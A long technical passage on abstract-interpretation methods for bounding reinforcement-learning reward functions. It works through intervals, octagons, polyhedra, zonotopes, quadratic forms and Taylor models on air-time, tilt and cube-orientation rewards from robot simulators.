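The H1 uses a cap of 0.4 seconds. Even if both times lie in [0, ∞), interval analysis gives [0, 0.4] for the reward, and [0, 0.1] after the weight of 0.25. This is the true range (worked by hand), and the analyser needs neither the episode length nor any relation between variables to find it.

The lower end still depends on the two times never being negative. The reward function reads them from a sensor object. In Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.sensors.contact_sensor.contact_sensor*, the sensor adds the elapsed time to one counter while the foot is in the air and to another while it is on the ground. The elapsed time is the current time minus the time of the last update. Neither timestamp has an upper limit in this code, so intervals give [0, ∞) − [0, ∞) = (−∞, ∞) for the elapsed time. The analysis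 then can't rule out a negative air time, and the reward's range becomes (−∞, 0.4]. An octagon can represent the constraint that the last update is never later than the current time, which restores the lower limit of 0. Alternatively, an engineer can state in a summary of the sensor that its counters are never negative.

A cap would work for ANYmal too. If the reward for a landing were `min(air, 1) - 0.5`, intervals would bound the reward for one foot by [−0.48, 0.5], while the true range is [−0.46, 0.5]. The cap would also change the task, because keeping a foot up for longer than a second would not increase the reward.

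## The air-time reward summed over an episode: polyhedra

The bound of 19.48 on a single landing leaves open whether one very late landing earns more than many ordinary ones. To bound the total for one foot over an episode, before weighting, the analyser can add three variables to a copy of the step loop:

```
if landed: total = total + reward; landings = landings + 1
time = time + 0.02
```

Let S be the total, a the current air time, k the number of landings and t the elapsed time in seconds. All four start at 0 and return to 0 at a reset.

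Intervals give no limit on S, because each landing can raise it and an interval state doesn't restrict the number of landings. Octagons bound a single landing exactly, but their bound on S is also infinite, because a finite one would require relating more than two variables, which octagons can't do. Multiplying the octagon's one-step bound by the 999 steps of an episode gives about 19,460, but this assumes that the foot completes a 20-second flight at every step.

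### A constraint on four variables

A landing adds the length of the flight minus 0.5 to S, and adds 1 to k. S + 0.5k is therefore the combined length of all finished flights. Adding a, the length of the current flight, gives the foot's total time in the air, which can't exceed the elapsed time:

S + a + 0.5k ≤ t

At the start, both sides are 0. There are three kinds of step, and none of them raises the left side by more than the right:

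| Step | Change in S + a + 0.5k | Change in t |
|---|---|---|
| Foot in the air | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Foot already on the ground | 0 | 0.02 |
| Landing | (a + 0.02 − 0.5) − a + 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.02 |

The constraint is therefore an invariant. If the foot has never landed, S is 0. Otherwise k is at least 1, so S is at most 19.98 − 0.5 = 19.48. A single landing on the last step gives exactly 19.48, so the bound is tight. The condition on the commanded speed doesn't change the bound. Rofunc's copy of the code draws the command only at a reset, so either every landing in an episode counts or none does.

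The invariant also settles the question about ordinary landings. For a given time in the air, each extra landing lowers the reward by 0.5. A foot that makes 28 flights of 0.7 seconds, touching the ground for only one step each time, earns 5.6, less than a third of what it would earn by hovering until the end. After weighting, one foot can earn at most 0.78 per episode and four feet about 3.1. Perfect tracking of the commanded forward and sideways speed earns 19.98, so the air-time reward can't outweigh the tracking reward over an episode. The unweighted bound of 19,460 per foot is too loose to show this, because it allows about 3,100 for four feet after weighting.

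### Constraints and generators

*Automatic discovery of linear restraints among variables of a program* (Cousot and Halbwachs, 1978) introduced the domain that can express this invariant. An abstract state is a convex polyhedron, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities. The polyhedron may be unbounded.

A polyhedron can also be described by its generators, which are its vertices (corners), its rays (directions in which it extends forever) and its lines (rays that extend both ways). For example, before the first landing the air time satisfies 0 ≤ a ≤ t. In the (a, t) plane, this is a wedge with one vertex at (0, 0) and two rays. The ray (1, 1) corresponds to staying in the air and (0, 1) to standing on the ground.

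A guard is easy to apply in constraint form because it just adds an inequality to the list. The join is the convex hull, the smallest convex polyhedron that contains both branches, and it is easier to compute in generator form, where the analyser combines the two lists of generators. Many libraries therefore keep both forms and convert between them. *On the Efficiency of Convex Polyhedra* (Zaffanella, 2017) describes the usual conversion from constraints to generators, which starts with the whole space and adds one constraint at a time. Each new constraint removes the generators that violate it. Wherever a violating generator is adjacent to one that lies strictly inside, the algorithm combines the two into a new generator on the boundary.

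*Efficient Generation of Correctness Certificates for the Abstract Domain of Polyhedra* (Fouilhé, Monniaux and Périn, 2018) handles an assignment x = e by adding a new variable x′ with the constraint x′ = e, removing the old x by projection and renaming x′ to x. Projection removes a variable but keeps everything that the constraints imply about the other variables.

After the program computes the reward for the first landing, the state contains S = a − 0.5 and 0.04 ≤ a ≤ t, where 0.04 is the shortest hop that counts. When the program then sets a to 0, projection first replaces the old value of a with S + 0.5, which leaves S ≥ −0.46 and S + 0.5 ≤ t (worked by hand).

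The join then combines two states:

| | Before any landing | After one landing |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | S = 0, k = 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ t | k = 1, a = 0, S ≥ −0.46, S + 0.5 ≤ t |
| Vertex (S, a, k, t) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (−0.46, 0, 1, 0.04) |
| Rays | (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0, 1) |

The hull has two vertices and three different rays. Converting it back to constraints by hand gives 0 ≤ k ≤ 1, a ≥ 0, S ≥ −0.46k and S + a + 0.5k ≤ t. The last constraint is the invariant, which neither state contained in this form.

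### Testing the widening by hand

The standard widening for polyhedra deletes every constraint of the old state that the new state violates. The result has fewer constraints each time, so the analysis must end. Halbwachs explains in *Delay analysis in synchronous programs* that the actual operator first rewrites the old constraints. If the old state satisfies an equation, its other constraints can be written in many ways, and the operator chooses a form that keeps as many of them as possible.

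With this operator, the air-time loop develops as follows (worked by hand, leaving out the episode limit):

| Stage | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Start | S = a = k = t = 0 |
| After one pass | S = k = 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ t ≤ 0.02 |
| After widening | S = k = 0, 0 ≤ a ≤ t |
| After another pass | 0 ≤ k ≤ 1, a ≥ 0, S ≥ −0.46k, S + a + 0.5k ≤ t |
| After widening | k ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, S ≥ −0.46k, S + a + 0.5k ≤ t |

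A further pass changes nothing, so the analysis finds the invariant after two widenings. Before the second widening, the old state contains a ≤ t. Because S and k are both 0 in that state, the operator may rewrite this constraint as S + a + 0.5k ≤ t, which the new state also satisfies. Without this rewriting, the analyser would keep a ≤ t and permanently lose the upper limit on S.

Delayed widening also works. After two ordinary passes, every landing has had a reward of −0.46, so the state still contains the equation S = −0.46k, and the analyser might store the invariant as a + 0.04k ≤ t. The third pass adds a landing after a longer flight, which leaves no equation. The analyser must then store the invariant in its original form, and even a widening without rewriting keeps it. An analyser without the rewriting rule therefore needs a delay of three passes.

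#### Reading off the bound

The largest value of S in a polyhedron can be found by linear programming, which maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. With the episode limit t ≤ 19.98 added to the final state, the maximum is 19.98 instead of 19.48. It occurs at k = 0, where a foot has earned 19.98 without ever landing. The join introduced this impossible state because one of the rays, (1, 0, 0, 1), raises S and t together without changing k.

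Partitioning removes it by keeping the case k = 0 separate, so that S is 0 there and at most 19.48 elsewhere. Halbwachs's "widening up to" does the same without splitting cases. The analyser takes the conditions for staying in the loop, and each widening keeps those that both states satisfy. Here it keeps t ≤ 19.96 at the loop head from the start, so no polyhedron extends to infinity. The join then also gives S ≤ 19.46k, which rules out a reward without a landing.

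| Analysis of one foot (worked by hand) | Range of the episode total |
|---|---|
| Intervals | (−∞, ∞) |
| Octagons | (−∞, ∞) |
| Octagon's one-step range times 999 | [−459.54, 19,460.52] |
| Polyhedra, episode limit added at the end | [−229.77, 19.98] |
| Polyhedra, widening up to the episode limit | [−229.77, 19.48] |
| True range | [−229.54, 19.48] |

The lower bound comes from a foot that lands as often as possible, once every two time steps, and loses 0.46 each time. The bound is slightly too low because the polyhedron allows a fractional count of 499.5 landings. As with octagons, an analyser should count time in steps to avoid rounding errors. The invariant then has whole-number coefficients, with 25k in place of 0.5k.

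Fouilhé and colleagues show how to make such a bound easy to check. By a result called Farkas's lemma, if a non-empty polyhedron satisfies an inequality, then adding up suitable non-negative multiples of its constraints gives that inequality or a stronger one. For landings, the sum is

(S + a + 0.5k) + (−a) + 0.5 · (−k) + t ≤ t + 0 − 0.5 + 19.98

which simplifies to S ≤ 19.48. Finding the multipliers takes a complicated program that may contain bugs, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. Fouilhé and colleagues proved their checker correct with the proof assistant Coq. An engineer could likewise put the multipliers in a comment beside the reward.

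#### Similar loops in control programs

Halbwachs's test programs use counters in much the same way. In one, a car with a top speed of 2 metres per second must stop within 4 seconds, and it hits an obstacle if it travels 10 metres first. The program counts the seconds elapsed (T), the metres travelled (L) and the metres travelled since the last full second (S). S returns to 0 every second, much as air time does on contact. The analysis finds L ≤ 2T + S. While the car is moving, T is at most 3 and S at most 2, so it has travelled at most 8 metres and can't hit the obstacle. The analysis took 0.3 seconds on early-1990s hardware.

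For another program, a subway train's speed regulator, the analysis proved that the train is never more than 19 track beacons ahead of or behind schedule. The number 19 does not appear in any of the program's conditions, just as 0.46 does not appear in the air-time code.

### Invariants without guessing

These successes don't carry over to every loop. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026) calls polyhedral widening "essentially an educated guess" that depends on how the analyser represents the polyhedron. The paper describes an alternative that is unaffected by linear transformations of the variables, such as a change of units. This method looks for an expression that grows by at most a fixed amount b in each iteration, so its total growth is at most b times the number of iterations.

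This suits the air-time loop well. The case table above shows that S + a + 0.5k − t never grows, so b is 0 and the invariant follows. The expression S + a + 0.5k grows by at most 0.02 per step, which gives the same bound without a clock variable.

*Max-Policy Iteration, Revisited* (2026) infers numeric invariants without widening or mathematical optimisation. It treats the invariant as the solution of equations with a maximum operator for each place where several paths meet. The method repeatedly chooses one argument for each maximum and solves the resulting simpler system.

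Monniaux (2026) proved in *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program has a suitable polyhedral invariant, even when the program is a simple linear system. An invariant may therefore exist even when an analysis fails to find one.

### The cost of corners

The main drawback of polyhedra is that the number of generators can grow exponentially. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners. Zaffanella timed the conversion for boxes:

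| Dimensions | Constraints | Generators | Basic conversion | With a faster adjacency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 26 | 8,192 | 0.12 s | 0.03 s |
| 14 | 28 | 16,384 | 0.45 s | 0.05 s |
| 15 | 30 | 32,768 | 1.66 s | 0.12 s |
| 16 | 32 | 65,536 | 7.00 s | 0.26 s |

Analysis of reward code normally starts from this worst case, because the input box is such a shape. Each of ANYmal's 12 joints has a position, a speed and a torque. A box for these 36 inputs has 72 faces and about 69 billion corners, far too many to list. Fouilhé and colleagues avoid the problem by storing only the constraints, and report performance comparable to a library that uses both forms.

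The other remedy is to split the variables into separate groups, as with octagons, and store a small polyhedron for each group. If every input is its own group, the box needs only 72 generators, two for each input. *Fast polyhedra abstract domain* (Singh, Püschel and Vechev, 2017) describes the library ELINA, which uses this method and updates the groups during the analysis. On large programs, ELINA was 100 to 100,000 times as fast as earlier libraries, with no loss of precision.

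Singh, Püschel and Vechev (2018), in *A Practical Construction for Decomposing Numerical Abstract Domains*, then found a general way to split existing domains, with smaller groups. They compared it with the first version of ELINA and with the Parma Polyhedra Library (PPL), which doesn't split variables. These are four of their 13 test programs, with the number of variables and the size of the largest group averaged over all joins:

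| Program | Variables | Largest group | PPL | ELINA, 2017 | ELINA, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| firewire_firedtv | 25 | 4 | 331 s | 0.4 s | 0.2 s |
| usb_core_main0 | 72 | 11 | 4,003 s | 65 s | 29 s |
| net_ppp | 58 | 28 | 10,530 s | 924 s | 891 s |
| p19_l59 | 358 | 8 | out of memory | 70 s | 12 s |

PPL ran out of memory or exceeded the four-hour limit on 8 of the 13 programs, while both versions of ELINA finished all 13. The gain was smallest for net_ppp, in which about half of the variables belong to one group. Polyhedra are more expressive than octagons, but analysis with them is not always slower. On another program, the polyhedra analysis took 1.9 seconds and the octagon analysis took 532 seconds, because the octagon widening took longer to converge.

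Reward code can easily create one large group, since a line that adds 12 joint penalties relates all of them to the total. The analyser can avoid this by projecting out each penalty as soon as the program has added it. The four feet in the air-time reward share only the clock, so analysing each foot separately, with four variables, loses no precision.

Zaffanella's test programs are closer to reward code in size. The last column gives the times for PPL with three additions that don't reduce precision. The additions use a simpler kind of polyhedron where the program has no strict inequalities, leave out unconstrained variables, and store equal variables only once.

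| Program | Lines | Intervals | Octagons | Polyhedra | Polyhedra with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| decompress | 495 | 8.3 s | 17.8 s | 15.6 s | 9.3 s |
| filter | 417 | 2.8 s | 7.8 s | 89.7 s | 18.8 s |
| adpcm | 468 | 1.8 s | 4.3 s | 15.3 s | 4.0 s |
| cover | 228 | 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 3.6 s | 2.5 s |
| fft1 | 136 | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 2.2 s | 1.3 s |

Polyhedral analysis is fast enough for programs of this length. An engineer who runs it once after each change to a reward would hardly notice the extra time.

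More recently, *Faster numeric static analyses with unconstrained variable oracles* (Arceri et al., 2025) trades precision for speed. Its method first runs a quick analysis to predict which variables the main analysis will leave unconstrained, then drops them. On 30 Linux drivers, this made polyhedra 2.24 times as fast (geometric mean) but weakened more than half of the invariants. The speedup would probably be smaller for reward code, because the input box bounds every input.

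### Template polyhedra and learned controllers

Template polyhedra are a compromise between octagons and general polyhedra. The user fixes a list of directions, called the template, and the analyser computes only the best limit in each direction. Intervals and octagons are special cases with standard templates. For the air-time loop, a template with S + a + 0.5k − t, −a, −k and t would be enough to prove S ≤ 19.98. The limit on the first expression is 0 from the start and stays there, so it needs no widening. However, the user has to think of that expression beforehand.

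In *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (2021), Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker used template polyhedra to try to prove that a trained agent controlled by a neural network never reaches a dangerous state, however long it runs. Earlier methods covered only a limited number of steps. Their method computes the states reachable after each step, as a union of template polyhedra, until a step adds no new states. For each template direction, it solves an optimisation problem that includes the network.

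In one of Bacci and colleagues' tasks, a car follows another at a safe distance. Intervals were so coarse that the computed range of distances reached zero. Octagons bounded the distance but also each car's position, which grows forever, so the analysis never converged. They therefore designed a template that bounds the distance and the difference in speed but leaves out absolute position. This is the same idea as bounding air time relative to the clock.

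| Task | Template | Agents proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | intervals or octagons | 11 of 11 |
| Following a car | custom | 20 of 22 |
| Following a car, noisy sensors | custom | 5 of 22 |
| Balancing a pole, steps of 0.001 s | custom | 4 of 6 |
| Balancing a pole, steps of 0.02 s | custom | 3 of 6 |

The remaining agents may still be safe, because the method can fail to find a proof or run out of time.

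These proofs are about states, not rewards, but they could supply a tighter input box. One reward for following a car is 1 − 0.02 · (d − d*)², where d is the distance and d* the desired distance. If d* is 10 metres and an invariant keeps d between 5 and 50 metres, this reward lies in [−31, 1] (worked by hand). This range would hold only for the agent in the proof, so it couldn't replace a bound that covers every agent during training.

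Researchers have since turned to the transfer functions of template domains. Solving an optimisation problem for every direction is slow, so libraries often fall back on intervals. Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2025), in *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, give an example in which ELINA's octagons bound x − y by 9, although the constraints in the octagon imply that it is at most −1. Their method builds a family of sound results and searches it by gradient descent, so the analyser can stop at any time and still have a valid bound. In tests with octagons, polyhedra and a simpler relational domain, it reached the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times as fast as existing methods.

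The method works for any template and can treat several assignments as one block, which avoids some of the precision loss between lines. It also covers quadratic expressions. General polyhedra handle linear assignments exactly, but they too need an approximation for a line such as `z = x * x`.

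## Orientation rewards: products, quaternions and lost precision

Linear domains have to approximate products, and rewards for a robot's orientation consist almost entirely of products. Robot simulators usually store an orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers w, x, y and z whose squares sum to 1. As *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) explains, a rotation by an angle θ has w = cos(θ/2), and (x, y, z) is a vector of length sin(θ/2) along the axis of rotation. A robot that hasn't turned has the quaternion (1, 0, 0, 0). Reversing all four signs gives the same rotation.

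Interval arithmetic loses no precision on a product whose factors share no inputs. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues) gives the reward p · (1 + u + s) for flying a small helicopter, where p depends on the distance to a target, u on the tilt and s on the rate of spin. Each of these three terms has the form 1/(1 + v²), with a different v. Each v occurs only once, so by Moore's theorem intervals give the exact range, (0, 3] (worked by hand). The four components of a quaternion, however, usually occur several times each, and the unit-length condition makes them depend on one another.

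### The penalty for a tilted base

Isaac Lab has a function `flat_orientation_l2` that penalises a walking robot whose base isn't level. It takes the direction of gravity as seen from the robot, which is (0, 0, −1) when the robot is upright, and adds up the squares of the two horizontal components. The rotation code is in Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.utils.math*. Expanding it by hand for this case gives

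gx = 2wy − 2xz

gy = −2wx − 2yz

penalty = gx² + gy²

Some libraries use the opposite signs, which doesn't change the penalty. With all four numbers in [−1, 1], each product such as 2wy lies in [−2, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4] for each component and [0, 32] for the penalty. The true range for unit quaternions is [0, 1], because the horizontal part of a vector of length 1 can't be longer than 1. The penalty reaches 1 when the robot lies on its side.

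Only a small part of this loss comes from the dependency problem. Multiplying out the squares and collecting terms turns the penalty into 4(w² + z²)(x² + y²). Each variable now occurs once, so intervals give the exact range for the box, which is [0, 16]. The remaining factor of 16 comes from the box, which includes points such as w = x = y = 1 and z = −1 that have length 2 and don't represent a rotation.

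The unit-length condition removes these points. Since (a − b)² is never negative, 2ab is at most a² + b². Applying this to both products in gx gives

|gx| ≤ (w² + y²) + (x² + z²) = 1

and the same argument works for gy. The penalty is therefore at most 2. To get down to 1, let s = x² + y². Then w² + z² = 1 − s, and the penalty is 4s(1 − s), or 1 − (2s − 1)² after completing the square. The results are as follows (worked by hand):

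| Expression and limits | Range of the penalty |
|---|---|
| Original code, four numbers in [−1, 1] | [0, 32] |
| 4(w² + z²)(x² + y²), four numbers in [−1, 1] | [0, 16] |
| gx² + gy², both components in [−1, 1] | [0, 2] |
| 1 − (2s − 1)², s in [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The last form also shows that a robot lying on its back gets no orientation penalty, which can't be seen from the range. The variable s is 0 for an upright robot, 1/2 for one on its side and 1 for one that is upside down, and the penalty is 0 at both extremes.

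#### Why linear constraints can't express unit length

The unit quaternions form a sphere in four dimensions. Intervals, octagons and polyhedra all describe convex sets, and any convex set that contains the sphere also contains everything inside it. A polyhedron with many flat faces can therefore, at best, approximate the solid ball from outside.

The solid ball would be enough to bound gx, because the argument above needs only w² + x² + y² + z² ≤ 1. An octagon captures a little of this inequality through constraints such as w + y ≤ √2 and w − y ≤ √2. Since 4wy = (w + y)² − (w − y)², these constraints and the matching lower bounds of −√2 limit 2wy to [−1, 1]. Treating the other products in the same way reduces the bound on the penalty to [0, 8] (worked by hand). But an analyser would need a special rule to do this, because the standard transfer functions for a product replace at least one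 factor with its interval.

Convex domains lose more precision when code divides by the length of a quaternion. Isaac Lab's function that converts a quaternion to a rotation matrix divides 2 by the sum of the squared components. For a unit quaternion, the result is always 2. But every convex set that contains all unit quaternions also contains (0, 0, 0, 0), so no polyhedron can rule out division by zero. Interval arithmetic would give [0.5, ∞) with the rule for squares, but the code writes each square as a product, and the product rule gives (−∞, ∞).

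### The cube reward and its clamp

In another of Makoviychuk and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot hand, the Shadow Hand, turns a cube to match a target orientation. With shorter names, the rotation part of the reward is:

```
diff = quat_mul(cube, conjugate(target))
n = norm(vector part of diff)
angle = 2 * asin(clamp(n, max=1.0))
reward = 1 / (abs(angle) + 0.1)
```

The conjugate reverses the target's rotation, so `diff` is the rotation that separates the cube from its target. Its vector part has length sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of that rotation, and the third line recovers θ from this length. Since θ lies between 0 and π, the true range of the reward is [0.308, 10].

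The textbook formula computes each component of a quaternion product as a sum of four products. With every input in [−1, 1], interval analysis bounds each component by [−4, 4] and the norm of three components by [0, √48], or about [0, 6.93]. The clamp then cuts this range to [0, 1]. Every later operation is increasing or decreasing on its interval, so the analysis ends with exactly [0.308, 10] (worked by hand).

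Isaac Lab multiplies quaternions with a faster method that needs 8 multiplications instead of 16, not counting a halving. The method multiplies sums of components and then cancels the unwanted terms. Interval arithmetic can't cancel them, so the bounds on the vector part of the product become ±24, ±16 and ±16, and the upper bound on its norm is about 33 (worked by hand). The clamp would hide this even larger loss of precision, because the reward's range after clamping is the same.

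The constant in the denominator sets the upper limit. In a similar task with a three-fingered robot, Makoviychuk and colleagues use 1/(3 · angle + 0.01), whose range is [0.106, 100].

The full reward for the Shadow Hand also subtracts 10 times the cube's distance from its target position and a small penalty for large actions, and adds a bonus of 250 when the cube reaches the target orientation. For distances up to 0.24 metres, at which the cube counts as dropped, and 20 actions in [−1, 1], the total lies in [−2.10, 260] (worked by hand). The version of the task in MotrixLab's *Shadow Hand Cube Repose* uses the same constants except for a bonus of 2, so its total lies in [−2.10, 12]. The bonus is 25 times the largest possible rotation reward in the first version and a fifth of that reward in the second.

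#### Without the clamp

The arcsine is defined only for inputs between −1 and 1. If the code omitted the clamp, the analyser would have to allow for inputs up to 6.93, and PyTorch returns NaN ("not a number") for any input above 1. The NaN passes through the remaining lines and becomes the reward, so a sound analysis must report that the reward may be NaN, which no interval contains. An analyser could instead raise an alarm and continue with inputs up to 1. It would get [0.308, 10] again, but that bound would hold only for runs in which the error never occurs.

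The alarm would be false in exact arithmetic, where the norm never exceeds 1, but correct in 32-bit arithmetic, where the norm can come out slightly above 1 when the cube is half a turn from its target. MotrixLab's version ends an episode if the rotation distance is NaN.

Isaac Lab's own penalty for orientation error computes the angle from the quaternion's vector and scalar parts with `atan2`, which accepts any pair of numbers, instead of using the arcsine. It then divides the vector part by sin(θ/2)/θ and takes the norm of the result. That divisor lies between 1/π and 1/2 for every rotation, but interval analysis treats its numerator and denominator as independent and so allows it to be 0. As a result, the computed range of the error is [0, ∞), while the true range is [0, π] (worked by hand). For unit quaternions, the final norm equals the angle already computed, so returning `2 * atan2(n,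 abs(w))` directly would give the exact range without a clamp.

#### What a clamp can hide

The clamp fixes the range, so the bound stays the same even if the earlier code is wrong. Suppose a bug doubles the length of the cube's quaternion. For a rotation of 60 degrees, the norm is then 2 · sin(30°) = 1, and the program computes an angle of 180 degrees. The reward falls from 0.87 to 0.31, which is still inside [0.308, 10].

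The formula that Makoviychuk and colleagues print for this reward has a different error, using a maximum where the code uses a minimum. As printed, the formula replaces every norm below 1 with 1, so the reward is always 0.308. A range analysis that started from a norm in [0, 1] would expose this mistake immediately.

Some clamps protect a division instead. Isaac Lab's function for inverting a quaternion divides by the sum of the squares, which it first clamps to at least 10⁻⁹. The clamp makes the bound finite, but intervals then allow each component of the result to reach ±10⁹, even though a unit quaternion's inverse stays within ±1. A clamp is useful for range analysis only if its limit is close to the values that the program computes. For the tilt penalty, `min(penalty, 1)` would give the exact range and wouldn't change the penalty of any unit quaternion, apart from rounding.

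### Keeping track of repeated factors

Without a clamp, an analyser needs a better way to handle products. The tilt penalty written as 4s(1 − s), with s in [0, 1], is a convenient test because its true range is [0, 1], but plain intervals give [0, 4].

#### Linearisation

Miné's *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains* describes a method that turns any expression into a weighted sum of variables, with intervals as weights, and simplifies the sum before evaluating it. At each product, the method replaces one factor with its interval and keeps the other as a symbol.

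For example, a programmer may write the penalty as 4s − 4s·s. Intervals with the product rule give [0, 4] − [0, 4] = [−4, 4]. Linearisation replaces s·s with [0, 1]·s, so the expression becomes 4s − [0, 4]·s = [0, 4]·s, and its range is [0, 4] (worked by hand). This removes the negative values, which the penalty never takes, but the upper bound is still too high.

The computed range depends on which factor of each product the analyser replaces with its interval. Miné illustrates this with x·y − x·z + z, which blends two quantities y and z with a weight x. Rewards that shift gradually from one goal to another have this form. With x in [0, 1], y in [0, 0.1] and z in [0, 0.2], the true range is [0, 0.2], but intervals give [−0.2, 0.3]. Replacing x with its interval gives [0, 1]·y + [0, 1]·z, which lies in [0, 0.3]. Replacing y and z, because their intervals are narrower, gives [−0.2, 0.3] again.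 An analyser could try every combination of choices, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of multiplications.

Linearisation also lets octagons and polyhedra use some information about products. If t lies in [−1, 1] and y is never negative, an octagon can derive −y ≤ t·y ≤ y. But linearisation can't help with gx, because 2wy and 2xz share no variable and nothing cancels.

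Miné combines linearisation with a second method, symbolic constant propagation, which records the expression last assigned to each variable. If a program sets y = x and then z = x − 0.5y, the analyser substitutes x for y and simplifies z to 0.5x. For x in [0, 1], this gives [0, 0.5] instead of [−0.5, 1]. On the three largest of five programs tested in Astrée, the two methods together reduced the number of alarms from 391, 141 and 282 to 0, 1 and 0, and cut the analysis time by 37 to 53 per cent. On the two smallest, the alarms didn't change and the analysis took almost twice as long.

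Symbolic rewriting can handle very large expressions. *Satire* (Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan, 2025) describes a tool that puts expressions into a standard expanded form before bounding them. The tool handles about 4 million operations in about an hour on a desktop computer, while an earlier tool handled about 200. But it bounds the rounding error of loop-free programs, so these results don't show how tightly it would bound a reward.

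#### Affine forms and zonotopes

An affine form writes each value as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. If two values depend on the same input, they share a noise symbol, and the shared parts can cancel. For s in [0, 1], the form is s = 0.5 + 0.5ε. Then 1 − s = 0.5 − 0.5ε, and the product is

4s(1 − s) = 4 · (0.25 − 0.25ε²) = 1 − ε²

An affine form can't contain ε², so the analyser replaces it with an affine term in a new noise symbol that covers its range, [0, 1]. The result is [0, 1], the true range (worked by hand). A cruder rule that allows any product of noise symbols to lie in [−1, 1] would give [0, 2].

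The possible joint values of several variables in affine form make up a zonotope, a symmetric polyhedron. *A zonotopic framework for functional abstractions* (Goubault and Putot, 2009) formalises an abstract domain based on zonotopes. Early versions of this domain are in the industrial analyser Fluctuat and the open-source library APRON. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of noise symbols, whereas most relational domains take at least cubic time. However, two zonotopes generally have no smallest zonotope containing both, so the analyser has to choose among several possible joins at every branch.

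Intervals are sometimes tighter than affine forms. For x in [0, 1], the exact range of x · (2x + 1) is [0, 3]. Intervals give this range, while affine forms give [−0.5, 3] (worked by hand). An analyser can compute both and keep the overlap.

An ordinary affine form cannot store the limits that a guard places on its noise symbols. If the code applies the penalty only to tilts of up to 60 degrees, s is at most 0.25 and ε lies in [−1, −0.5]. The true range of the penalty is then [0, 0.75], but the affine form still gives [0, 1]. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (2010) adds constraints on the noise symbols and approximates each product around the centre of their restricted range. For the penalty, this centre is ε = −0.75, and the computed range narrows to [0, 0.81] (worked by hand).

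#### Quadratic forms and templates

Quadratic forms also keep terms such as ε² and ε₁ε₂, so the penalty is exactly 1 − ε². Finding the range of the final quadratic form is NP-hard in general. *Quadratic Zonotopes* (Adjé, Garoche and Werey, 2014) approximates it with semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices that runs in polynomial time. For ε₁ − ε₂ − ε₁², bounding each term separately gives [−3, 2], while the paper's method gives the exact range, [−3, 1.25]. The upper bound is tighter because the method treats ε₁ − ε₁² as a unit, which never exceeds 0.25.

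The same kind of optimisation can use the unit-length condition, if the analyser has a template that includes quadratic expressions. With w² + x² + y² + z² in the template and its limit set to 1, semidefinite programming can look for a way to write 1 − gx as a sum of squares. One exists:

1 − gx = (w − y)² + (x + z)²

Squares are never negative, so gx is at most 1. Readers can check this identity by multiplying it out, much as they can check a polyhedral bound using the multipliers in the previous section.

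Adjé and colleagues tested their domain on a program that approximates the arctangent with a polynomial. For inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic with the product rule gives ±1.919, APRON's constrained affine forms gave ±1.349 and quadratic forms gave ±1.003. The arctangent itself stays within ±0.785. For inputs in [−10, 10], the affine forms did better than the quadratic forms, with ±1.478 against about ±1.6. They found that APRON's domain usually does better in programs with several guards, while theirs suits polynomials. They were disappointed by the semidefinite programming, which added a lot of time and usually improved the bounds very little.

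### Taylor bounds and splitting the box

Another approach uses derivatives. The mean-value form bounds a function f on an interval X with centre m by

f(m) + f′(X) · (X − m)

where f′(X) is an interval containing every slope of f on X. For the penalty with s in [0.4, 0.6], the centre value is 1 and the slope, 4 − 8s, lies in [−0.8, 0.8]. The result is 1 + [−0.8, 0.8] · [−0.1, 0.1] = [0.92, 1.08]. Plain intervals give [0.64, 1.44], and the true range is [0.96, 1] (worked by hand). On the whole interval [0, 1], however, the slope lies in [−4, 4] and the mean-value form gives [−1, 3], which is as wide as the plain result.

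A Taylor model combines a higher-degree polynomial with a guaranteed error bound. The polynomial 1 − 4(s − 0.5)² represents the penalty exactly and gives its exact range on any interval centred at 0.5. *A constructive computer-assisted existence proof for a Calabi--Yau metric* (2026) uses Taylor models on graphics processors to check the estimates in a geometry proof, so the method works for calculations far larger than a reward function.

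All of these bounds improve when the input box shrinks. If a robot stays nearly upright, with x and y in [−0.1, 0.1], intervals bound the original tilt penalty by 0.32 instead of 32, although the true maximum is 0.078 (worked by hand). When the inputs really do cover a wide range, the analyser can split the box into small pieces, bound the function on each and join the results. For 4s(1 − s), splitting [0, 1] into k equal parts gives these ranges (worked by hand):

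| Parts | Plain intervals | Mean-value form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [−0.25, 1.75] |
| 10 | [0, 1.2] | [−0.01, 1.03] |
| 100 | [0, 1.02] | [−0.0001, 1.0003] |

The excess shrinks in proportion to 1/k for plain intervals and 1/k² for the mean-value form. According to *Rigorous lower bounds for the domains of definition of extended generating functions* (2025), the error of a Taylor model of degree n shrinks like the (n + 1)th power of the box's width, which corresponds to 1/kⁿ⁺¹. To benefit from this, the analyser must also compute the polynomial's range accurately. *Divide and Discard* (2026) combines the mean-value form with splitting to bound the state of a nonlinear system, because the mean-value form alone can be too loose when the nonlinearity is strong.

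#### The cost of splitting

Splitting each of d inputs into k parts requires kᵈ evaluations. With 10 parts per input, one quaternion requires 10,000 evaluations, and the cube reward, which depends on two quaternions, requires 100 million. Reducing the error by a further factor of 10 multiplies the number of evaluations by 10ᵈ for plain intervals and by 10 to the power d/2 for the mean-value form. For one quaternion, those factors are 10,000 and 100.

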